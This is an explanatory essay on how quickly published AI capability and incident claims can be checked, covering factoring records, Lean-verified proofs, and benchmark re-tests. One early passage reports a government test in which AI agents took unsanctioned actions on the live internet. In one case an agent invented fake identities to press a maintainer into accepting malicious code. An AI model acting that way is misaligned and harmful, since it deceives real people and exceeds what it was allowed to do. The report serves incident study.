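# Checking AI capability and incident claims that must be published quickly

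## Claims, checks and reasons to hurry

AI companies, the organisations that test their models, and government agencies regularly announce what an AI system can do, or what went wrong with one. They publish many of these claims before anyone has fully checked them. Sometimes they could have waited, but often they had a fair reason not to: the news was leaking, a law set a deadline, or people outside the organisation needed a warning.

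A capability claim is a public statement that an AI system can do something, such as prove a theorem, reach a test score or find flaws in software. For example, Weis (2026) reported using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to factor a 270-digit number on September 19, 2026. The report, *RSA-896*, is a single web page that gives the number and its two 135-digit factors. The number, also called RSA-896, is one of the challenge numbers that the company RSA Security published as a test of RSA, a widely used encryption scheme. Each challenge number is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can recover the primes behind a real key can read the messages it protects.

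An incident claim is a public statement about harm or unauthorised behaviour involving an AI system, including its extent and cause. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on a cybersecurity challenge it had run 122 times with AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the institute's count of 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol with its misuse filters off. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

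Developers (the companies that train AI models) make both capability and incident claims. So do evaluators (which test models or review claims about them), officials, and individual engineers on social media. An evaluator can have a stake in a claim. The institute, for example, was describing its own test and had an interest in how the episode looked.

Most people who rely on the claims can't check them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, name users, policymakers, investors and insurers as people who are affected by AI systems but have little means of scrutinising them. Possible victims, such as the maintainers of other open-source projects, are also an audience for incident claims.

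### What each kind of check can establish

The claimant's own check is the weakest kind because outsiders can't tell how good it is. It may be very good, since the claimant has the logs, the model and the staff. It is also usually the fastest check, and often the only one available at first disclosure, the first public account by a party with direct knowledge. Brundage and colleagues describe the practice as companies "checking their own homework" and point to its poor record in other industries. Omission is a bigger worry than falsehood. When OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing mathematical problems in the summer of 2026, it put the cost at under $2,000 each, but, as the programmer Willison (2026) noticed, it did not say on how many problems the same spending had produced nothing. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the model succeeded in ten attempts out of ten or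 ten out of a thousand, which would be very different capabilities.

The next check is for an outsider to read the documents carefully, which can reveal contradictions, missing controls and conclusions that don't follow. This works better for refuting a claim than for confirming one. In the cryptography mailing list thread *Scientist claims to have broken RSA 2048, is this for real?* (2023), Paul Hoffman asked the claimant for the paper, got it quickly, and concluded with a cryptographer's help that it was gibberish. A well-written document is harder to assess. Brundage and colleagues observe that public material rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation, and rarely lets a reader judge whether the results generalise or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

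Outside access to data, models and staff solves part of that problem. Reviewers can choose which transcripts (records of individual agent runs) to read, question employees and run the model themselves. How much this establishes depends on how much they still take on trust, which Brundage and colleagues propose to make explicit with four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, auditors rely on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At the highest level, they could rule out materially significant deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put the best existing practice at level one and judged levels three and four not yet feasible. Companies also tend to grant access through one-off contracts and to have considerable influence over the review's timing, scope and publication. The findings can be out of date within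 days or weeks because the system keeps changing.

Replication means repeating a test or analysis, preferably with other people doing it, to see whether the result recurs. It can rule out a fluke or a slip in one team's setup. It can't show that the test measures what it is reported to measure, since a flawed test will give the same flawed score twice. Incidents can be replicated only in part, because an evaluator can rerun the challenge but not the event. A few clean reruns are also weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The institute found unsanctioned action in about 8% of runs, averaged over all the models. At that rate, ten reruns would all come out clean about 43% of the time, and an investigator would need about 35 to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour even once.

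Computer-checked proof is the strongest kind of check. Software such as Lean verifies every step of a formally written argument, which settles whether the formal statement is true about as firmly as anything can. It works only for claims that can be written as mathematics, which excludes every incident claim and most capability claims. Outsiders also need the files to repeat the check. On November 25, 2026, Google announced that Cogentic, its system of agents, had proved a better guarantee for the time needed to factor whole numbers and had formalised the proof in Lean. According to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026), the Lean files were to follow in a later publication. On the day of the announcement, outside mathematicians could therefore only read the 54-page paper, which is the second-weakest kind of check.

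### Why some checks take a second and others take months

Anyone can check the RSA-896 claim by multiplying the two factors. The last three digits can be checked by hand: the factors end in 919 and 489, the product of those is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391. A computer can multiply the full numbers in well under a second. Finding the factors takes far more computation. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, a slightly smaller challenge number, on September 3. That took about 4,900 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day) and cost an estimated $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026).

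This asymmetry makes it reasonable to follow the 2023 thread's blunt rule and ignore anyone who claims to be able to break RSA-2048 but doesn't supply the factors of a challenge number or something equivalent. An honest claimant loses little by meeting this demand, because publishing the factors would prove the ability without revealing the method.

But the multiplication shows only that the factors are right. Lu's first post was a string of 130 digits followed by the words "divides RSA-260". One division confirmed the claim, but the post didn't explain how Lu had found the number. In Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, the reporter treated Lu's line about "good old paper and pencil" as a probable joke and supposed that Lu had sampled primes at random until one divided evenly. The reporter also wrote that the feat seemingly involved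 no AI, while noting conflicting reports from Devin, Cognition's own AI agent. Another Cognition engineer had suggested that the work took at least seven months. Random sampling could not have been the method, because there are roughly 3 × 10^127 primes with 130 digits, too many for any number of computers to find the factor by guessing.

Six days after the post, Lu published a technical account. Lu had used the general number field sieve, the standard algorithm for numbers of this size, running on heavily optimised open-source software. Devin agents had helped write and tune the code, and the main computation had taken about two weeks. Readers could confirm the result in seconds, but they had to wait six days for the method and then rely on Lu's account of it. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes Weis as an Anthropic researcher who used Claude and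 idle GPUs, but arithmetic on the factors likewise cannot show how much of the work Claude did.

No check as simple as multiplication can establish why a model behaved as it did. Suppose investigators want to know why an agent invented identities to deceive a maintainer. The agent may have mistaken the live internet for a simulation, read its instructions as permission, or been trained in a way that rewarded finishing the task by any means. All of these could produce much the same transcript. The agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, may help, but it may not show everything that drives the behaviour.

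The investigators therefore have to change one condition at a time and rerun the test often enough to see a difference. If a change cut the rate of bad runs from 8% to 4%, they would need around 550 runs under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. If they suspect the training, they may also have to train altered versions of the model, so answering even a short question can take months.

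### Publishing early and waiting

The best reason to publish early is that people can still act on the warning. A maintainer who hears that agents have been inventing contributors can recheck recent submissions, but this helps much less after the code has shipped. Some laws also require a report of a serious incident within a fixed time, even if the investigation is unfinished.

Claims can also emerge through leaks. In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had found a way to break RSA. They came partly from a blog comment by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). Aaronson wrote that he had heard many rumours of a fast factoring method and didn't know how much credence to give them. He later struck the comment out, but by then others were repeating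 the rumour, and Elon Musk had replied to one of them that he had heard it too.

According to the blogger thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Charles Hoskinson claimed to have been briefed on an unpublished Anthropic paper and, on November 29, posted a hash of its title, a code computed from the title that anyone can test guesses against. Someone had recovered the title by 7:10 the next morning, and Anthropic published the paper that evening. It is unclear whether the leak determined the publication date.

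The papers' main result turned out to be a quantum algorithm against some of the mathematics behind two newer encryption standards, and nothing in them concerned RSA. The algorithm was faster than known methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. In the meantime the AI companies had kept quiet, and Ciaran Martin, formerly of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the situation "a clown show".

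Competition and money are also reasons to publish quickly. Lu's factoring record lasted 16 days, and for the first six there was no published method. Willison noted that OpenAI's ten mathematical results came a few days after Anthropic announced cryptographic findings. A company raising money has a reason to show investors good results quickly but no such reason to show them bad ones, so investor pressure probably speeds up capability claims more than incident claims.

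But hurried accounts contain more errors, and details of an unrepaired weakness can help attackers as much as victims. Anthropic gave drafts of its papers to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing. Elliot Glazer, quoted by thezvi, called this a failed attempt at responsible disclosure and blamed weeks of secrecy for an unnecessary panic. In thezvi's view, critics were wrong to conclude that nothing serious was going on, because official warnings two days later rested on other, still unpublished findings. Glazer is right that the released result was harmless in the short term, but Anthropic knew that partly because it had tested whether the attack could be extended to widely used systems, which takes time. Companies can ease the conflict between speed and caution with staged disclosure, publishing in planned steps as they confirm facts or as it becomes safe to release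 them.

First impressions are another, rather underrated reason to wait. *Scientific American* edited its RSA-260 article on September 9, the day Lu described the use of AI agents, but the edit only clarified a sentence about how RSA works and left in the statement that Lu had seemingly used no AI.

### Facts, extent, cause and framing

A hurried statement can go wrong in four ways, and a check that catches one may miss the others.

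A claim can be wrong about whether the event happened at all. As far as anyone has shown, the November rumour that a company had cracked 2048-bit RSA was wrong in this way.

A claim published quickly can describe a real event but misstate how many systems or runs were involved, or how often it happened. The institute's figure of 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs is informative because somebody went through all the runs. An investigator who has read a third of the transcripts can give only a minimum, which readers tend to mistake for a total. OpenAI's capability claim of ten proofs is also incomplete, since nobody outside the company knows how many problems it tried.

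Errors of cause are mistakes about how or why something happened. In the early accounts of RSA-260, for example, the result was beyond dispute, but the supposed method was very different from the real one.

Framing is the hardest of the four to correct, because readers can come away with the wrong idea even when every sentence is true. During the November scare, Schneier (2026) warned in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* that a publishable code-breaking result, even one that stuns the field, is very different from one that breaks real traffic.

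Google's factoring theorem shows how wide that difference can be. Mathematicians write the running time of such algorithms as L_N[a, c], which is roughly exp(c · (ln N)^a · (ln ln N)^(1−a)) for a number N. The guarantee from 1992 was L_N[1/2, 1], and the new one is L_N[1/3, 105]. The smaller exponent makes the new guarantee better for large enough N, but the larger constant makes it worse for smaller numbers. Leaving out the smaller terms, the new guarantee is better only for numbers of more than about 18 trillion digits, and RSA-2048 has 617 digits. Exame accurately reported in its headline that a 34-year-old mark "linked to cryptography" might have fallen to Google's AI, and the article explained that the work did not break RSA in practice. A reader who saw only the headline could easily have thought it did.

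## Mathematical results: announcements before and after checking

Mathematical announcements have also led to headlines that misstated what an AI system had done. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems, questions left behind by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues them, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a paper that solves it. GPT-5 had found existing papers in which people had already solved the problems.

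Weil deleted the post, and the correction came within a few days. Earlier that month, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had described GPT-5's work accurately, praising it as a search tool because it had found a 20-year-old solution to one of the "open" problems. Weil's post confused finding a solution with producing one, and an email to Bloom would have caught the mistake. The accurate claim was still worth making, since old solutions can be very hard to find.

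The argument over AI results at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 was about who had marked the answers. The Olympiad is a contest for school students with six problems worth a total of 42 points. On July 19 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, according to Greenbot's *AI reaches human-level math reasoning at IMO 2025* (2025). Three former medallists had marked the proofs for OpenAI and agreed on the scores. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, but the Olympiad's own coordinators had marked its answers.

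The threshold for a gold medal that year was 35 points, so losing one point would have meant silver. In *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*, Jackson (2025) reported an objection from DeepMind's Thang Luong that OpenAI hadn't used the official marking guidelines. The same article wrongly calls another critic, Mikhail Samin, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. OpenAI published the proofs, and no one seems to have found a mistake in them that would cost a point, but the score still depends on markers whom OpenAI chose.

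The two companies also disagreed about when they were free to announce. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, wrote that the Olympiad's board had asked AI companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the recognition they deserved. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that an organiser had asked OpenAI only to wait until after the closing ceremony, which it did.

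In February 2026 a group of mathematicians from Stanford, Columbia and elsewhere ran an exercise called First Proof, which made a repeat of the Erdős mistake much less likely. They picked ten questions they had answered in their own research but not published. They first posted the answers in encrypted form, then released them on February 13, about a week after the questions. OpenAI said six of its model's proofs had a high chance of being correct. Within about another week it withdrew one of the six, its answer to problem 2, after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis.

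This correction was fairly easy because OpenAI had named the problems and said that it wasn't certain. Anthropic (2026), a competitor, approved of the exercise in a monthly roundup but added that the details of how OpenAI had solved the problems "matter a lot". OpenAI disclosed that its staff had chosen the best of several attempts for some problems, so its count of solved problems reflects the staff's choices as well as the model's ability.

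In all of these cases, the check depended on a few people who could read the mathematics. That was still true in May 2026, when OpenAI announced the solution of an 80-year-old geometry problem and published comments from outside experts alongside it (Scientific American, *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). People can't read quickly enough to check every proof when models produce hundreds, some more than a thousand pages long. By September, OpenAI was publishing proofs that a computer could check.

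### What a proof checker does

To use Lean, a person or an AI model writes both a mathematical statement and its proof as code. Until recently this was slow work. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician Kontorovich recalls formalising the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as numbers get larger, with software engineers who volunteered a few hours at weekends.

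A very small example is the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k + k

theorem even_add (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines a whole number n as even if there is a whole number k with n = k + k. The theorem line states that if m and n are even, so is m + n. Everything after the first "by" is the proof. Because m and n are even, there are numbers a and b with m = a + a and n = b + b. The last line gives a + b as the number whose double is m + n, and an automatic routine called omega does the arithmetic.

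When someone runs this file, Lean expands it into a complete proof in which every step names the rule or earlier theorem behind it. Lean then passes this proof to its kernel, a small program that applies the basic rules of logic. The kernel confirms that a + b is a whole number and that the argument ends in the equation m + n = (a + b) + (a + b). It then works out what the whole proof establishes and accepts the theorem if that matches the theorem line.

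If the author had given a instead of a + b, omega would have had to prove that m + n = a + a, which is false unless n is zero, and Lean would have stopped with an error. If a bug in omega produced a bad argument, the kernel would reject it. Readers therefore have to trust only the kernel, so it doesn't matter much whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable AI model wrote the proof.

Kernels can have bugs too. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the usual remedy is to run the same proof through several kernels written in different languages, since they are unlikely to share a bug.

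### Definitions, axioms and the written paper

If the first line of the example had ended in "n = k" instead of "n = k + k", every number would count as even, and Lean would accept a theorem stating that 7 is even. The kernel cannot detect this, because a definition is whatever its author writes. Somebody has to read the definitions behind a theorem and decide whether they match what mathematicians mean by the words.

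Such mistakes do happen. In *MENTA v6*, a post on the Lean community's forum, González (2025) announced a formal result about the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry". ("Sorry" is a Lean keyword that stands in for a missing proof.) Five minutes later, another user pointed to a line in the code whose comment described the zeta function, the subject of the hypothesis, as a stub, so the result Lean had verified wasn't about the zeta function.

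The other obvious loophole is axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. An author can add an axiom that contains the desired result. This is easy to detect because a single command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, and the list also shows any use of "sorry". Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, so anything else on the list needs an explanation. But someone other than the author should run the command. Washburn (2025), in *New Member*, offered the same forum a 9,250-line "axiom and sorry-free" proof of the whole Yang–Mills problem, and 49 minutes later a reply reported that Lean rejected the code.

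Even when the definitions and axioms are fine, the check covers only the Lean version of an argument, and AI companies often publish a written paper beside it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show how much the two can differ. They wrote a wrong proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. Their proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to turn the argument into Lean, and it returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². A reader who saw only that the file compiled might have concluded that the written proof was sound.

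They then found mismatches in a much more important proof. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, with both a write-up and a Lean formalisation. One lemma in the paper controls a function using four more derivatives of the source than of the result, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, which makes it weaker. The two versions also differ in a bound on pressure and the argument for it. This doesn't threaten the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI said that its models may have found two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who borrows a lemma from the paper can't rely on the Lean check for it, and readers had no public warning of this for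 four weeks.

### Yang–Mills: a checked proof that outsiders couldn't see

Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe the forces between subatomic particles. Its predictions agree extremely well with experiment, but no one had proved that the quantum version is mathematically consistent in four dimensions. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof that the theory exists and has a "mass gap" (Douglas, 2004, *Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem*). A mass gap means that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero. OpenAI's model proved that the theory exists but not that it has a mass gap.

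OpenAI's announcement gave an unusually clear account of its timing, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (Woit, 2026). The model produced a written proof on September 9. OpenAI postponed the release until the Lean formalisation was complete, on October 16, because the work was so long and complex. It announced the result on October 26.

But at that point it published neither the Lean code nor the 1,147-page written proof. It had asked the physicist David Gross, a Nobel laureate at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to form and lead an outside group to examine them. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) lists the four other members: Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton, and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook. Woit, a critic of hype in physics who writes a blog at Columbia University, objected that only Jaffe was an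 expert on rigorous constructions of this kind. His objection matters less than it would have for a written proof, because the group could rely on Lean to check the logic, and Douglas had already worked on formalizing quantum field theory in Lean.

The group declared itself satisfied on November 10. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the group had checked that the formalisation, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. The members said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. So they checked what a kernel can't and relied on the kernel for the rest, which seems the right division of labour. They published the Lean code but held back the written proof until later in the month.

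The secrecy drew more criticism than the mathematics. OpenAI had recently set up an advisory group of nine mathematicians, including Edward Witten and Timothy Gowers. El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* reports that OpenAI doesn't pay them and that they are free to publish their advice. The advisers publicly called for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills material. Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* discusses a later statement in which Gross's group defended itself. The group said that OpenAI had brought it a claim it had neither expected nor solicited, and that it had felt responsible for checking the claim before distributing it.

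This would be a good reason if nobody had yet heard of the claim, but OpenAI reversed the usual order of staged disclosure by publishing the claim first. For two weeks, nobody outside the group could test it. A commenter on Woit's blog compared this to a preprint server that posts extraordinary titles and abstracts but withholds the papers. By October 26 the Lean code had been ready for ten days, and publishing it then would have endangered no one. Within hours of its release, other people were using AI agents to derive written explanations from it, according to Woit's *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, so keeping the original explanation private no longer achieved much.

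The remaining dispute is about the word "existence". OpenAI described its theorem as part of the Millennium Prize problem. Woit replied that the official description of the problem, Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" unless the solver also establishes properties of the limit. The usual way to construct such a theory is to replace space with a grid and make the grid finer and finer. A compactness argument shows that the theories on these grids stay within bounds, so some sequence of them must approach a limit, but it may reveal little about that limit. For example, the numbers 0, 1, 0, 1, … stay within bounds, and one can pick from them a sequence that approaches 0 or one that approaches 1.

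Woit holds that OpenAI proved existence only in this weak sense. But Jaffe co-wrote the exclusion and sat on the committee that accepted the proof, so Jaffe presumably thought the result met the condition. Witten, the other author, called the proof a "very important milestone". Jaffe and Witten's judgement of what they meant by their own problem should probably count for more than Woit's. Either way, the theorem in the Lean code is correct, and the dispute is about what to call it.

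Woit has a stronger case against another part of the announcement, OpenAI's claim of "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles. The group's November 10 assessment covered only pure Yang–Mills theory. The material it released later that month included a construction that was evidently the one OpenAI meant, but Woit pointed out that this construction has no Higgs field. In the Standard Model, that field gives many particles their mass, so the construction falls well short of what OpenAI claimed.

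A Lean check also doesn't show who had the ideas. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s, and Witten told the reporter that with "ten Balabans" people would have finished the proof by the 1990s. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted the proof but complained that it didn't properly credit the earlier human work it rests on.

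OpenAI had faced similar complaints before. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's August press release about a result on another old question, the soficity problem, left out two recent papers that had made real progress. One mathematician thought that OpenAI's own mathematicians had tried to give credit in the paper and blamed "the big PR machine" for the rest. OpenAI promised small updates to the paper that week. In September, 25 Fields Medal winners wrote in an open letter that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to cite relevant earlier work. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes the letter alongside a more serious accusation by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, that OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes had built on unpublished work by him and a collaborator. OpenAI denies this. Rerunning the proof can't settle the dispute, because a proof can compile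 whether or not its ideas were borrowed.

### The Riemann hypothesis: certified in a day

The collaborator was Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who soon made a different kind of announcement. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge worked on it with Claude for about six weeks and found a proof late on November 15, 2026. Anthropic was about to go public, so he asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce the result. On November 20 Alpöge released a four-page note and a Lean library of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, which together contained everything anyone needed to check the proof.

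The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis came without a conventional paper. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* gave a careful account of what people knew that day. One independent project had confirmed that its copy matched the release, but its full computer check was still running. Experts also had to confirm that the code stated the problem correctly and that the proof used no hidden assumptions.

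The checks took about a day. On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the theorem's statement and its proof. Mathlib is the shared library of formal mathematics that most Lean projects build on. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed the communities' announcement, which Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes at length.

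Loeffler and Stoll had already done the part that is hardest for people. Well before anybody had a proof, they put the zeta function and a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis into Mathlib, as described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Given their definition of the function, the statement takes about a line: if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Alpöge's library contains a proof of that exact statement, so nobody had to ask whether Alpöge or Claude had quietly changed the problem. Comparisons of the versions with two independent tools showed a match.

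Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Dozens of people rebuilt the library on their own machines without finding an error.

Several programs then checked the logic, including Lean's own kernel, a separate kernel called nanoda written in Rust, and two others, con-leche and con-ron, that come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The verifiers ran them on an exported file that contains the library's proof steps but no runnable code. This guarded against malicious code in the original files, which have 17 million lines that no one has read.

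The certificate came out before every check had finished. According to the Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), Sutherland's log still listed two checks as running on November 22: a pass of Lean's standard kernel over the full export and an end-to-end check. By then the kernel had accepted the files one by one, and independent checkers had accepted the whole export, so the remaining runs were additional confirmation. Sutherland's log was public, so readers could see which checks had finished. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also repeated the checks and found no errors.

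Gross's group took 15 days to check about a million lines, while the Lean and Mathlib communities took one day to check 17 million. Length adds little difficulty when computers do the checking. The Riemann proof was quick to check because its formal statement was old, public and written by other people, and because anyone could start checking on the first afternoon. Yang–Mills theory had no agreed formal statement, so the five physicists had to judge without outside help whether a new one captured the problem. Before the code came out, a commenter on Woit's blog had said they had never seen a standard list of checks that would convince people a construction really was Yang–Mills theory. Mathematicians could remove much of this delay by agreeing on formal statements of famous problems before anyone claims to have solved them.

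A few details of the Riemann announcement needed correcting or narrowing. Alpöge said that the proof also covered the generalised Riemann hypothesis. It does for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for the wider families of functions to which mathematicians sometimes extend the name. Mint reported that the work had produced more than 250,000 pages. That number came from a joke, for which Alpöge later apologised, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

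Understanding the proof will take longer than checking it did. Alpöge admits not having mastered all the mathematics in it. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, turned out to use many familiar ideas, whereas this one looked completely different at first glance. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. Before it considers awarding the prize, its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

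## Benchmark scores and what outside re-testing found

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. The score depends on which questions, model version, surrounding software, computing budget and grading method the tester chooses. If a company and an outside tester choose differently, they can both honestly report very different scores for what looks like the same test.

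The choice of questions matters because models learn from huge amounts of internet text, which may include a published test and its answers. For this reason, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs puzzle tests for AI, reports top scores only on questions it has withheld, according to its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Benchmark owners also add and drop questions, so a re-test a few months later may use a different set. The model can change too, since companies often keep adjusting it between announcement and release.

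The harness is the software that gives the model the questions and controls which tools it can use and what it remembers. The budget sets how long the model may reason and how many attempts it gets. With the same harness, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on one ARC Prize test at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, uses automatic tests to decide whether a model has fixed a fault in real software. METR, an evaluator in Berkeley, examined fixes that had passed those tests and reported in a March 2026 entry in its *Notes* that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

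### GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal, then complete each level. ARC Prize also counts the player's actions and compares them with the median for people who completed the same level.

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, but Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that it did so only with a special test setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize, not OpenAI, verified the 100% score.

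ARC Prize had explained the two setups in September, when it tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. On the games it solved with both, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster and used about half as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). With the Standard harness, the model probably spent much of its effort repeating earlier reasoning.

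Astra's 70.3% is the score to use for comparing companies, because it comes from a setup that gives every model the same minimal interface. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on that setup, so Astra trailed a rival there despite being the first model to reach 100%. The 100% supports the claim that Astra can solve these games efficiently when it has the memory features OpenAI designed for it. That score is probably more useful to someone deciding whether to use Astra.

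Neither number shows that Astra can learn anything a person can. ARC Prize warned when it launched the test, and again in September, that a top score would not prove this. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real-world situations lack.

ARC Prize began publishing two scores after a dispute in July. OpenAI had reported a score of 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol using its own settings, while the official score was 7.8%. The Decoder explained that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons require a standard setup without provider-specific settings, though people disagreed about whether ARC Prize's setup relied on an outdated interface. Both arguments are right, and by September ARC Prize was running the test both ways and labelling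 the results.

It published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on launch day, September 3, along with a table of scores at every reasoning level, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The 99.9% score was the best of six adapter scores in the table, but the lowest was 96.7%, so choosing the best one made little difference.

Public accounts still both overstated and understated what the scores showed. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that achieved artificial general intelligence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported warnings that the record scores relied on "heavy prompt optimization", but the adapter that ARC Prize describes changes what the model remembers, not the wording of its instructions. The Next Web's headline is also overstated, because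 the harness can't solve a game by itself.

### Earlier disputes: o3 and Llama 4

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. No other model had passed 2% at the time. Outsiders couldn't test o3 until OpenAI released it on April 16, 2025. Two days later, Epoch AI reported that the released model scored about 10%.

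Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computation. OpenAI had also used a version of the benchmark with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later one with 290. The model had also changed. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 in December, said the released versions were smaller than the one it tested, and an OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the product for speed and everyday use.

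The December figure may well have been accurate for the system OpenAI tested, but it was a poor guide to the one people could use four months later. OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed this publicly only when OpenAI announced o3. It said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, but outsiders had no way to check that.

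When Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for the Maverick model on LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The rating put Maverick in second place. But Meta disclosed in small print that the rated model was an "experimental chat version" it had optimised for conversation, and people who downloaded Maverick got a different model.

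LMArena said within days that Meta should have made this clearer. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the answers themselves, and it added the public version to the ranking. By April 11 that version ranked 32nd. The correction took six days, compared with four months for o3, largely because Meta had released the public model immediately and anyone could run it.

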